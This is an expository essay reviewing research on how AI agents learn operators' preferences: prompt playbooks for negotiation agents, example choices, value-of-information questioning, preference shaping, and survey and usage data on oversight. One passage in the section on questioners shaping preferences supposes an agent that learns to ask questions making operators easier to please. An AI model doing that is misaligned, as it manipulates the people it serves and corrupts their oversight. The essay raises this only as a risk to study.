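People can differ in which lotteries they prefer. *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, removed such differences in taste by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote one "strategic playbook" for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000. A deal gave the two sides $4,000 to divide, and neither gained anything without one.

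The agents then bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. Each person's bonus was their two agents' average gain divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always split the $4,000 evenly would earn $2. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. For comparison, other people bargained over the same car themselves.

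If the wording of the prompts had made no difference, the spread of outcomes would have come only from randomness in the model. In fact, according to Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on Imas's talk *Agentic Interactions*, 73% of the variation traced back to the individuals who wrote the prompts. Measured traits, such as demographics and negotiating experience, explained about 17%. A numerical representation of the prompts' text explained 63%. (These shares overlap, so they should not be added together.)

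*Agentic Interactions* (2026), the published abstract of the study, reports that outcomes were at least as spread out when agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves. People bargaining directly most often split the gain evenly. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that even splits made up about 35% of deals between people and 14% of deals between agents. eLLMo uses the study to promote the simulated customers it sells, so its figures need some caution.

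Imas and colleagues call the skill that separated the participants "machine fluency", meaning how well a person can instruct an agent to pursue their objective. They see it as a possible new source of inequality, because two people with the same goal and the same model can get very different results.

The experiment cannot fully separate this skill from skill at bargaining. A seller could clearly write "accept the first offer above $18,500", and the agent could obey, but the seller would still do badly. Something like this seems to have happened in the competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), where participants also wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that many of them assumed a ruthless agent would do best, but that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. These participants had apparently conveyed what they wanted but were wrong about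 what would work.

Instructions had less effect in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Each agent's instructions came from a short interview that Claude conducted. Employees who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more items or get significantly better prices, once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices. The choice of model did affect prices. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 earned sellers $2.68 more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and saved buyers $2.45, when the median price was $12. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

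By contrast, Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference. Differences in study design might explain this. Their participants wrote complete playbooks and practiced with them, while the employees in *Project Deal* mostly gave a general style. Anthropic also compared its best model with its smallest, which is a wide gap.

Sale price is the wrong measure of whether an agent followed a strategy preference. One employee in *Project Deal* wanted an agent that bargained like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up from listing to sale. This may not have raised the price, but the employee got the manner they had asked for. Similarly, an operator who writes "ask me before deleting anything" for a migration wants to be asked, whether or not asking improves the result.

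### From lotteries to ways of working

Lotteries are close to an ideal case for learning preferences from choices, because the screen showed every payment and probability, along with each lottery's average payment and variability, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. By contrast, an operator choosing a migration plan has to weigh several attributes, and a probability such as the 4% chance of an outage is someone's estimate.

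Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, studied when people want an assistant to offer to draft an email, which is closer to a strategy preference. Fifty people made 750 choices between scenarios and then ranked four features of the emails by importance. They ranked urgency first on average, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. A rule with weights based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on people's behavior.

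This supports using example choices over stated preferences, though again by only a few points. The rankings were also less wrong than they sound, because urgency and effort nearly tied, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Ranking features is also a crude way to instruct an assistant. A person could say in one sentence that they want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unusual ones, and no ranking of the four features would convey that.

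More specific statements seem to work better. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated responses from 21 models. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favor models that others saw as strong on it. But their priorities did not predict how they responded to measurable text features meant to capture those qualities. Written requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the request came from an earlier conversation. By the same logic, "stop before deleting files" should guide an agent better than "safety is very important to me".

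The same study's results are discouraging for learning from examples when many features matter. People differed consistently in how they weighed features such as length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual weights well. Adding personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up that re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's data was only marginally better than training it on everyone's.

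The migration example shows why a few choices can leave so much open. Suppose the agent knows only that the operator chose Staged over Checked. Under the additive rule, this means that

0.143 × w(outage risk) + 0.667 × w(interruptions) > 0.571 × w(time) + 0.643 × w(cost)

The left side covers the attributes on which Staged is better, and the right side covers those on which Checked is better. The operator's weights satisfy the inequality, and so do those of someone who cares only about interruptions and would prefer Fast.

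If the operator also chose Staged over Fast, the agent can rule that person out. But the weight on outage risk could still be anywhere from just over 25% to 100%. An operator with a weight of 26%, and the other 74% on interruptions, would refuse six interruptions to cut the outage risk from 4% to 0.5%, while an operator with a weight of 100% would accept them. The agent can't tell from these two choices alone which kind of operator it is working for.

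Asking for a third choice, this time between Checked and Fast, would distinguish these two operators. As with the lotteries, which examples the agent sees matters as much as how many. Alternatively, the operator could write, "Interrupt me as often as you need to if it prevents an outage."

### What examples leave out

Some instructions cannot be inferred from example choices. An operator might want the agent never to delete the old database until someone has checked the new one. Choosing among Fast, Checked and Staged would never reveal this, because none of the three includes it. A weight could not express it either, because the additive rule lets large enough savings in time and money make up for any loss, whereas a prohibition excludes any plan that violates it.

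Rare events are a similar problem. If each staged migration has a 0.5% chance of an outage, an operator would see one every 200 migrations on average. Their past choices are unlikely to show whether, during an outage, they would want the agent to return to the old system at once or wake someone up first. They could write this down in advance if they thought of it.

Operators often don't think to mention a preference, and examples of their past choices can help reveal it. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. The traveler's previous bookings might have shown that they avoid long layovers. But examples can also mislead. In *Project Deal*, an agent bought an employee the exact snowboard the employee already owned. A record of past purchases would have made that snowboard look like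 an excellent choice, while a rule against buying duplicates would have prevented the purchase.

The lottery experiment measured accuracy only against people's later choices, but faithful guidance also has to match what the operator endorses. An agent that predicted every choice correctly would reproduce each person's reversals. Some people might stand by those reversals, but others might want the agent to treat both questions alike once they saw that the second was the first with its probabilities divided by four. Since showing helped most among people with many reversals, part of its advantage may come from copying patterns that they would reject.

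In this way, an operator could pass the effects of a badly designed form on to the agent. Someone who picked Fast because the form described it as having a "96% chance of no outage" would be teaching the agent to respond to that description. The agent could not separate the preference from the wording that helped produce it.

A written rule can be just as biased as example choices, but the operator can read it and object. This is a reason to study the prompts Claude wrote from people's choices, apart from their accuracy. If an agent wrote "you accept longer delays only when the outage risk is above 2%", the operator could correct the figure or delete the sentence, which is much harder to do with a list of old choices. Ellis and Huang tested such prompts only as predictors, so we don't yet know how often people would endorse the rules inferred from their choices.

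## Letting an AI system ask the questions

An operator who chose Staged over both Checked and Fast could still put anywhere from about 25% to 100% of the weight on outage risk. Another question would narrow this range, but the best one depends on the answers so far. An AI system can choose each question after seeing those answers, which a fixed form can't do.

### Choosing the next question

*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) describes the basic procedure. The system starts with a probability distribution over the person's possible weights and asks them to compare two options. It then updates the distribution using Bayes' rule and repeats the process until it can recommend an option close to the best. It doesn't have to learn the weights exactly. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) points out that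 complete information about preferences takes a lot of effort to collect and usually isn't needed to make the best decision.

A standard way to choose the question is by its expected value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines in essence as

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) × EU\*(r) − EU\*

Here q is a question, r is a possible answer, and P(r | q) is the probability of getting that answer. EU\* is the expected value of the best plan given what the system believes now, and EU\*(r) is the expected value of the best plan after receiving r. The sum runs over all possible answers. A question has value only if at least one answer would change the plan.

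Suppose an agent planning the database migration thinks that its operator has one of three sets of weights:

| Possible operator | Probability | Outage risk | Time | Interruptions | Cost | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Staged (0.767) |
| Hurried | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Checked (0.664) |
| Busy | 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Fast (0.700) |

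If the agent asks nothing, it should pick Staged, which has the highest expected value across the three (0.680). It could also ask one of these questions:

| Question | Who would say yes | Best plan after yes | Best plan after no | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would you accept 1 more point of outage risk to save seven hours? | Hurried, busy | Staged | Staged | 0 |
| Would you accept 2 more points of outage risk to save seven hours? | Hurried | Checked | Staged | 0.029 |
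| Would you accept 2 more points of outage risk to avoid six interruptions? | Busy | Fast | Checked | 0.020 |

The two-point question about time is worth the most. If the operator says yes, they must be hurried, and Checked is worth 0.6643 to them. If they say no, the probability that they are cautious rises to 71%, and Staged has an expected value of 0.7286. The value of asking is therefore 0.3 × 0.6643 + 0.7 × 0.7286 − 0.680 = 0.029.

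The agent learns more about the operator from the one-point question, because its two answers are equally likely, but Staged is the best plan after either answer. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) draws the same distinction between reducing uncertainty about a person and improving the recommendation they get.

### Deciding when to stop

The agent should stop asking questions when the next answer is worth less than the interruption. If each interruption counts as a loss of 0.02 on the same scale, the agent asks the two-point question about time and then stops. After a yes, it has nothing left to learn, and after a no, the question about interruptions would be worth only 0.019.

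Under this rule, the agent looks only one question ahead, which keeps the calculation simple but can miss a better sequence. The agent could start with the one-point question, stop if the answer is no, and ask the two-point question about time if the answer is yes. It would always find the operator's best plan, using 1.5 questions on average. After subtracting the penalty for asking, this sequence gains 0.013, compared with 0.009 for the simpler rule.

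The calculation also assumes that people answer exactly as their weights imply. If they answer the other way 10% of the time, the value of the two-point question about time falls from 0.029 to 0.019, which no longer justifies the burden of asking it. Since wording alone can change people's answers, an agent that ignores this kind of error will ask too many questions and trust the answers too much.

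Setting the penalty for a question is difficult because the operator's dislike of interruptions is part of what the agent is trying to learn. With these weights, the penalty for one of the six interruptions is 0.017 for a cautious or hurried operator and 0.083 for a busy one, for an average of 0.03. If a question counts as a full interruption, the agent should run Staged without asking anything. The penalty is probably smaller when the operator is still typing the request.

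In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to language-model agents. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. They tested it on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game of 20 Questions. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 utility points when questions carried a high penalty. The method also accounts for what is at stake, unlike the common alternative of asking whenever the agent's confidence falls below some threshold. An agent that is 90% sure should probably ask before deleting the old database, but not before naming a log file.

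*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions an agent asks and adds two penalties, one for questions that are hard to read and one for questions whose answers are unlikely to help. For the second, an AI judge scores how useful the answer should be, and the penalty is 1 minus a tenth of that score. By this measure, six requests for routine approval burden the operator more than six questions that could each change the plan.

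### Questions written by a language model

The calculations above require a list of attributes and a set of possible answers. A language model can ask open questions instead, which may bring up an attribute nobody thought to list. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025). They told OpenAI's GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could, given the conversation so far, without calculating what the answer would be worth.

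The study tested three types of question. In one, the model invented an example for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they enjoyed articles about health. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what their hobbies were and why they enjoyed them.

The experiment had 388 participants and tested GPT-4 on three tasks: predicting which articles a person would want to read, when they thought stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable, and which strings of text they thought looked like valid email addresses. Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions or writing a prompt, then judged 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 strings. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from what the person had written. For the article task, the researchers also had some people label real articles, chosen either at random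 or to cover a wide range of topics.

The main measure was how much probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer, with extra credit for improving early. On this measure, for articles and email addresses, open-ended questions did significantly better than every non-GATE method. For the moral questions, they did about as well as written prompts. When Li and colleagues looked only at predictions after the full five minutes, GATE was still generally ahead, but many of the differences were no longer significant. So the clearest benefit is that the model learns faster, which matters if the operator has limited patience.

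People generally found that answering questions took no more mental effort than writing a prompt, and often less, especially when they only had to judge examples or say yes or no. They were also too confident in their prompts. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well their prompts covered their preferences about articles at 5.3, but lowered that rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. For the moral questions, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

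For email addresses, the prompts participants wrote made predictions slightly less accurate than having no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Answers to questions can be misleading in the same way. Another participant said an address didn't need a period after the @ symbol, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 correctly predicted that the participant would accept it, but the newer GPT-4o took the answer too literally and predicted a rejection.

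Language models can also keep returning to one topic. One person told Mixtral, an open model, that they liked post-apocalyptic fiction and got a long series of questions about it. When they asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for real emergencies. An agent that estimated the value of each answer would have had a reason to change topics.

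*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) tests a system called CLIPR, which turns a user's answers into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." CLIPR asks again only if its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and it rejects any new rule that would lower its accuracy on earlier decisions. In a study with 30 people and up to five initial questions, CLIPR chose the preferred action in 84.0% of familiar kitchen scenarios, compared with 69.5% for GATE. In less familiar scenarios, the two were nearly equal, with CLIPR at 87.3% and GATE at 85.3%.

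People can inspect these rules, just as they can inspect the prompts that Claude wrote from people's lottery choices. 96.7% of participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately. This is encouraging, but it is easier to agree with a sensible-sounding rule than to check how it would apply in an unusual case.

### Interviews before the work begins

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that helps people work out their preferences during a conversation. In their first study, 21 people watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid shared with other agents, and judged whether it behaved respectfully. The system showed them varied examples and asked for their reactions. It then guessed which features they were using and suggested others they might consider. Once they were satisfied with their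 definition of respectful behavior, it asked about the example it was least sure of.

After the conversation, each person labeled 50 new examples. A language model that had the whole conversation predicted the labels with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases. The same kind of model without the reflective dialogue reached 59%. In a second study, nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, and the figures were 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. The conversations in the two studies took 16 and 18 minutes on average, much longer than most operators would spend on a single migration.

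More examples sometimes worked better than reflection. In the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 labeled examples from one person predicted that person's other judgments with 79% accuracy. In the apple study, a similar network reached only 59%. Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps most when people differ widely and there are few examples to learn from.

In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had led them to revise their idea of respect. They labeled the test examples after the conversation, so the system could have scored well partly by predicting ideas it had suggested. The version without the dialogue had no access to those ideas, so the gain of nine percentage points may reflect both a better understanding of participants' views and influence on them. People may well prefer their revised definitions, but accuracy doesn't measure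 how much of a definition the system discovered and how much it added.

The interviews in Anthropic's *Project Deal* were shorter, at under ten minutes. Claude asked employees what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and sometimes followed up. For example, when one employee asked for a cowboy persona, Claude asked how dramatic it should be. The employees' agents then made 186 deals without checking anything with them. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should operate this way in the real world.

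Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But satisfaction is weak evidence that an agent had good guidance. Of 28 people who had the stronger model in one trial market and the weaker one in another, 11 preferred the results from the weaker model, even though it generally got worse prices. The project also had no comparison group whose agents worked without an interview, so it can't show how much the interviews helped.

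### Asking once the task is under way

An interview can't cover every choice that will come up. In *Project Deal*, one employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned. The employee could have prevented the purchase by answering one question at the time, but *Project Deal* didn't allow the agent to ask it.

*Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning* (Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick, 2021) is an early account of how an agent could plan to ask about the user's preferences during a task. In its example, a tour guide suggests climbing a hill for the view, notices that the tourist looks tired, and offers a café instead. The planner treats asking as an action with its own cost and makes a plan that branches on the answer. It looks for the plan with the highest total value across the possible kinds of user, after subtracting the cost of every action,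 including questions.

They tested this on simulated users in four settings, including city tours and a bartender choosing drinks. The agent that asked questions reduced total cost by 6.6% to 9.9% compared with a planner that never asked and used average preferences. In three settings, they also restricted questions to relevant moments, such as asking about museums only at a museum. This reduced total cost by 6.7% to 8.0%, slightly less than when the agent could ask at any point. If an answer would change the whole route, it is better to ask before setting off.

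These results show that asking questions can help, but they don't establish that asking during a task is better than a good interview beforehand, because the comparison planner never asked any. The simulated users also answered without error, and their preferences never changed.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds the option of acting and letting the user correct the result. Its system, REVOIR, compares the expected benefit of asking first with that of acting and being corrected later. If an action is easy to undo, acting may be best even when the agent is unsure. An agent migrating a database could therefore choose a batch size without asking, but should be much more willing to ask before switching off the old system.

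The timing of a question also affects how disruptive it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that interruptions harm people's work more at some moments than at others, and that people need time to recover from badly timed ones. It also points out that there had been more theory than measurement of when agents should ask. For the migration, a sensible compromise would be for the agent to ask about outages and waiting time at the start, and about unexpected errors when they occur.

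### When the questioner shapes the preference

The methods so far mostly assume that the operator already has a preference for the agent to find. In Lindsay and colleagues' system, answers never go out of date, so uncertainty about the user can only fall. Hyk and Saisubramanian also assume stable preferences, so a drop in CLIPR's accuracy must mean that its rules need correcting. If operators form their preferences during the conversation, these systems could treat preferences they influenced as ones they discovered.

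An agent's questions can influence an operator even when the agent isn't trying to persuade them. If it asks about possible disasters before it asks about delays, the operator thinks of risks first, and query theory predicts that this will make reasons for speed harder to think of. An agent trained to finish tasks with few complaints could also learn to ask questions that make operators easier to please, and it would then appear to understand them better.

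Li and colleagues checked for this kind of influence by comparing people who had answered GPT-4's questions with people who had only written prompts. The share who said yes to each test question was about the same in both groups. This is good evidence that the questions didn't push everyone in the same direction. It doesn't rule out changes that offset each other, such as one person becoming stricter about stealing bread and another more lenient. Five minutes is also a short time compared with months of work alongside an agent.

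In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran argue that since AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, designers should set limits on that influence. They model a person's preferences and beliefs as changing over time in response to both what the system does and how it presents information and asks questions. A system may then try to improve the person's well-being only in ways that meet five criteria:

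| Criterion | What it requires | Example for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system doesn't increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values | The agent doesn't use tonight's impatience to override a commitment to reliability |
| Reflective endorsement | The person still approves when they look back | The operator would choose the same plan again after the migration |
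| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far or too fast compared with a baseline | An operator who arrived wanting approvals doesn't give them all up after one conversation |
| Epistemic integrity | The system doesn't make factual errors behind a preference worse | The agent doesn't exaggerate the chance of an outage |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what the person wants, the system keeps their options open | The agent keeps the old database running |

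The criteria depend on each other. Reflective endorsement is based on the person's final preferences, so a sufficiently persuasive system could pass by changing what the person approves of. Bounded influence guards against this by comparing the person's preferences with what they would have been under a different policy. It adds up the difference over time and limits both the total and the change at any one step.

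The baseline is the hardest part to apply to elicitation. If an operator had no view about interruptions before the conversation, there is no settled preference to compare the result with. Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on the setting and suggest that an AI tutor might be compared with a human one. By analogy, an agent's questions could be compared with those of a careful human analyst, though two analysts might lead the same operator to different answers.

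Kanwal and Tran also leave open how large the limits should be and how to measure preferences and the distance between them. They describe their proposal as a starting point and say the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A tool that runs one migration needs much less protection of this kind than an assistant that has questioned the same operator every day for a year.

### Teaching people to answer as the system expects

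A different approach is to influence people's answers so that a learning system can interpret them correctly. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two pieces of behavior they prefer, and a program uses their choices to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each step. This inference depends on an assumption about how people choose.

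Most systems assume that people go by partial return, the total reward earned within the piece of behavior they saw:

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step and r_T the reward for the last. Another possibility is that people go by regret, which measures how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

V\*(s) is the highest expected reward from situation s onward, and Q\*(s, a) is the highest expected reward after taking action a in s. The sum covers every step, so regret is zero if the agent takes the best action at each one. Under either model, people usually prefer the better-scoring behavior but sometimes choose the other one.

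In the experiments, a vehicle on a grid lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts ten moves away, so the best possible total is 40, and an observer sees only its first three moves:

| First three moves | Partial return | Most it can still earn | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight toward the destination | −3 | 43 | 0 |
| Directly away from it, picking up a coin | −2 | 37 | 5 |

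Someone judging by partial return would prefer the detour, while someone judging by regret would prefer the direct route. If the program assumes partial return but people judge by regret, it could wrongly infer from their rejection of the path with the coin that they dislike coins. A similar mistake could happen with the first hour of a migration, when an operator might prefer that the agent make a backup even though doing so produces little visible progress.

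The researchers taught every participant the scoring rules, then tried to move their choices toward one model or the other:

| What changed | People per group | Choices moved toward partial return? | Choices moved toward regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen showed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate it and practiced | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People trained on one game and chose in another | 10 | Yes | No |
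| Only the wording of the question changed | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

The wording experiment compared a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one about which path had better immediate outcomes and one about which path reflected better decision-making. In another version of the game, with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked which path people would prefer to start with. They wanted people to consider where each path would leave them, but the question significantly moved choices toward the regret model instead. So even a carefully designed question may not have the effect researchers want.

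In most of the experiments, the program learned a better reward function when people's choices fit its assumptions. The clearest exception was when people were trained to use partial return in the same game, and the program did worse than with untrained people. Regret also seems closer to how people naturally judge paths. In the experiment with two games, untrained people fit the regret model better than trained people fit the partial return model.

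### Clarifying a preference or replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their approach changes how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That reasonably describes their experiments, because the researchers set the rewards and could check the program's results against them. Participants had no preferences of their own about coins that the training could replace. With a real operator, nobody has the correct reward function to check against, and if the operator's preference is still forming, teaching them how to express it may also change it.

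Still, some shaping is necessary. Swing weighting also trains people to answer in a form that a model can use. Telling an operator that the plans' outage risks differ by only 3.5 percentage points could change their answer a lot, but it gives them a relevant fact and leaves the judgment to them.

The agent is more likely to replace an operator's preference when it also supplies the judgment. Saying "Most teams find that two interruptions are enough" suggests an answer to an operator who may not have one yet. The agent could instead describe what happens with two interruptions and with six, then let the operator choose. If it does suggest a consideration, it could record which parts of the final guidance came from the operator and which from its suggestions, so the operator can review them separately.

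Replacement can also happen when the agent treats the answer to a narrow question as the answer to a broader one. An operator can truthfully say that Fast makes the most progress in its first hour and still prefer Staged. Asking about progress is fine if the agent uses the answer only to learn about progress.

Finally, coaching can hide a preference that doesn't fit the agent's model, such as a ban on deleting the old database before someone has checked the new one. If the agent accepts only weights, the operator could learn to give "keeping the old database" a weight of 40%. Their answers would then fit the model perfectly, even though the model wouldn't include the ban.

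## What operators say about oversight and what they do

A survey can also miss a preference if none of its answers fit. Surveys about AI agents often ask how much of a task people would hand over. An operator might want an agent to carry out a whole migration but still want to approve the final switch to the new system. Whether they answer "all of it" or something less, the survey won't record that they want to approve the switch.

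### Why "how much automation?" is not enough

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine tasks from a pool of 45, which ranged from booking travel to managing a budget, and said how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. People chose "none" in 16.0% of cases, "a little" in 17.7%, "a moderate amount" in 25.6%, "a lot" in 25.8% and "the entire amount" in 15.0%.

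People who wanted at least some automation then described how the AI should do the task. Of 2,156 usable answers, 48.0% asked it to carry out work itself, 66.2% asked it to help or work alongside them, and 25.6% asked for both. One person wanted an agent to adjust a health routine by itself but wanted to approve major changes. Another wanted it to find an appointment time and ask before confirming. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, where the agent does much of the work and a person keeps authority over the decisions that matter most. They divide delegation into four parts, which could look like this for the migration:

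| Part of delegation | What it covers | What one operator might want |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | How much of the work the agent does | The agent copies and checks every record |
| Collaboration | How involved the person is along the way | The operator answers questions if the agent gets stuck |
| Leadership | Who directs the work | The agent decides the order and size of the batches |
| Authority | Who approves, reviews or overrides important actions | The operator approves the switch to the new system |

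This operator would answer "the entire amount", but so would someone happy for the agent to switch systems without asking, so the answer doesn't distinguish them. Counting interruptions wouldn't either, because the operator might value one approval just before the switch more than the other five approvals in Checked put together.

Wheeler and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between how much collaboration people wanted and how much automation they wanted, after adjusting for other factors. Each extra point of collaboration went with a change of 0.012 points in desired automation. This suggests that automation and human involvement are not opposite ends of one scale. However, the collaboration question asked how much the task would need to succeed, so it measured what people expect from the AI as much as what they want.

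The survey is weaker evidence of how many people want the final say. None of its rating questions covered authority, and only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly reserved review, approval or a final decision for a person. The true share is probably higher, since Bond and colleagues found that people omit about half of their objectives unless prompted. The tasks were also hypothetical, so nobody had to put up with the interruptions they asked for.

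Answers to a single question about automation also reflect attitudes that have little to do with oversight. In Wheeler and colleagues' analysis, desired automation rose by 0.47 points with each extra point of trust in the agent. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) reports that workers also wanted more automation for tasks they considered pointless, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of perceived pointlessness. The same workers chose between 12 pairs of opposite traits for an agent, and for pointless tasks they favored agents that were fast, simple, practical, decisive and rule-following. Those answers would be much more useful than an automation score to an agent deciding how to work.

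### Wanting to be involved or expecting to be needed

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in early 2025 about 844 tasks from 104 occupations. Workers' average desire for automation was above the midpoint of the scale for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69.4% of the responses at or above the midpoint, was to free up time for more valuable work.

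The researchers also asked workers how much collaboration each task would need, from none (the AI handles it alone) to essential (the AI needs continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9% and a lower one for the rest.

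Shao and colleagues interpret this as workers wanting more control than the technology requires. But like Wheeler and colleagues, they asked how much collaboration would be "needed", so the two groups may have disagreed about what AI could do. When workers described how they imagined using AI, 28.0% expressed worries or negative feelings, and 45.0% of those mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or abilities. People who want to check an agent's work because it makes mistakes may stop wanting to once it improves, but those who want the final say because they are responsible for the result will probably still want it.

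Shao and colleagues also compared workers' desire for automation with use of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. The ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. They conclude that usage records can miss what workers need. This is plausible, but use may also have been low because those occupations employ few people or because some employers didn't allow the chatbot. The records came from December 2024 and January 2025, when few people had used an agent at work.

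### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent, while it works. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

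Over the same range of experience, users interrupted the agent more often. Those with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users stopped it in around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic explains these trends as a change in how people oversee the agent. If both trends instead measured how much control people want, they would seem contradictory. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned approvals off has to step in while the agent is running. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they wanted the same amount of control.

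The group of people being compared also changes between the first session and the 750th. The comparison covers accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked giving the agent so much freedom may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

Interruptions can still be informative because people often explain them. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions by cause:

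| Common reasons for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The second and fourth reasons are clearly about how the agent works. A correction may be only about the result, so an agent that asked more questions after every interruption would often misunderstand why the operator interrupted.

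### Rejecting plans but approving commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. People may well review plans more carefully than single actions, but the two figures could differ this much even if people gave both the same attention.

One reason is that a plan contains many decisions. Suppose users object to 3% of individual decisions and reject a plan if they object to any part of it. If the objections are independent, the chance that they reject a plan with n decisions is

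1 − 0.97ⁿ

For ten decisions this is 26%, and for 16 it is 39%, the rate Anthropic reported. Real objections are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how much of the gap could come from the number of decisions people are judging at once.

Users also decide more of the plan than of its execution. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Someone who has already agreed to a plan has less reason to object to the commands that carry it out.

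The stakes also differ. Rejecting a plan before work begins may require only a sentence about what to change, while refusing a command can stall work already under way. Most commands are also routine, and a bad plan could waste hours. For all these reasons, the gap is not a clean test of procedure invariance. A clean test would ask similar users to approve the same decision, such as deleting the old database, either as part of a plan or as a command, with the same information and consequences.

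The figures suggest that an agent is likely to learn more by presenting a plan than by asking for another routine approval, because users often have feedback on plans. The figures don't show that users would be content for the agent to run every command without asking.

### Approvals from habit and fatigue

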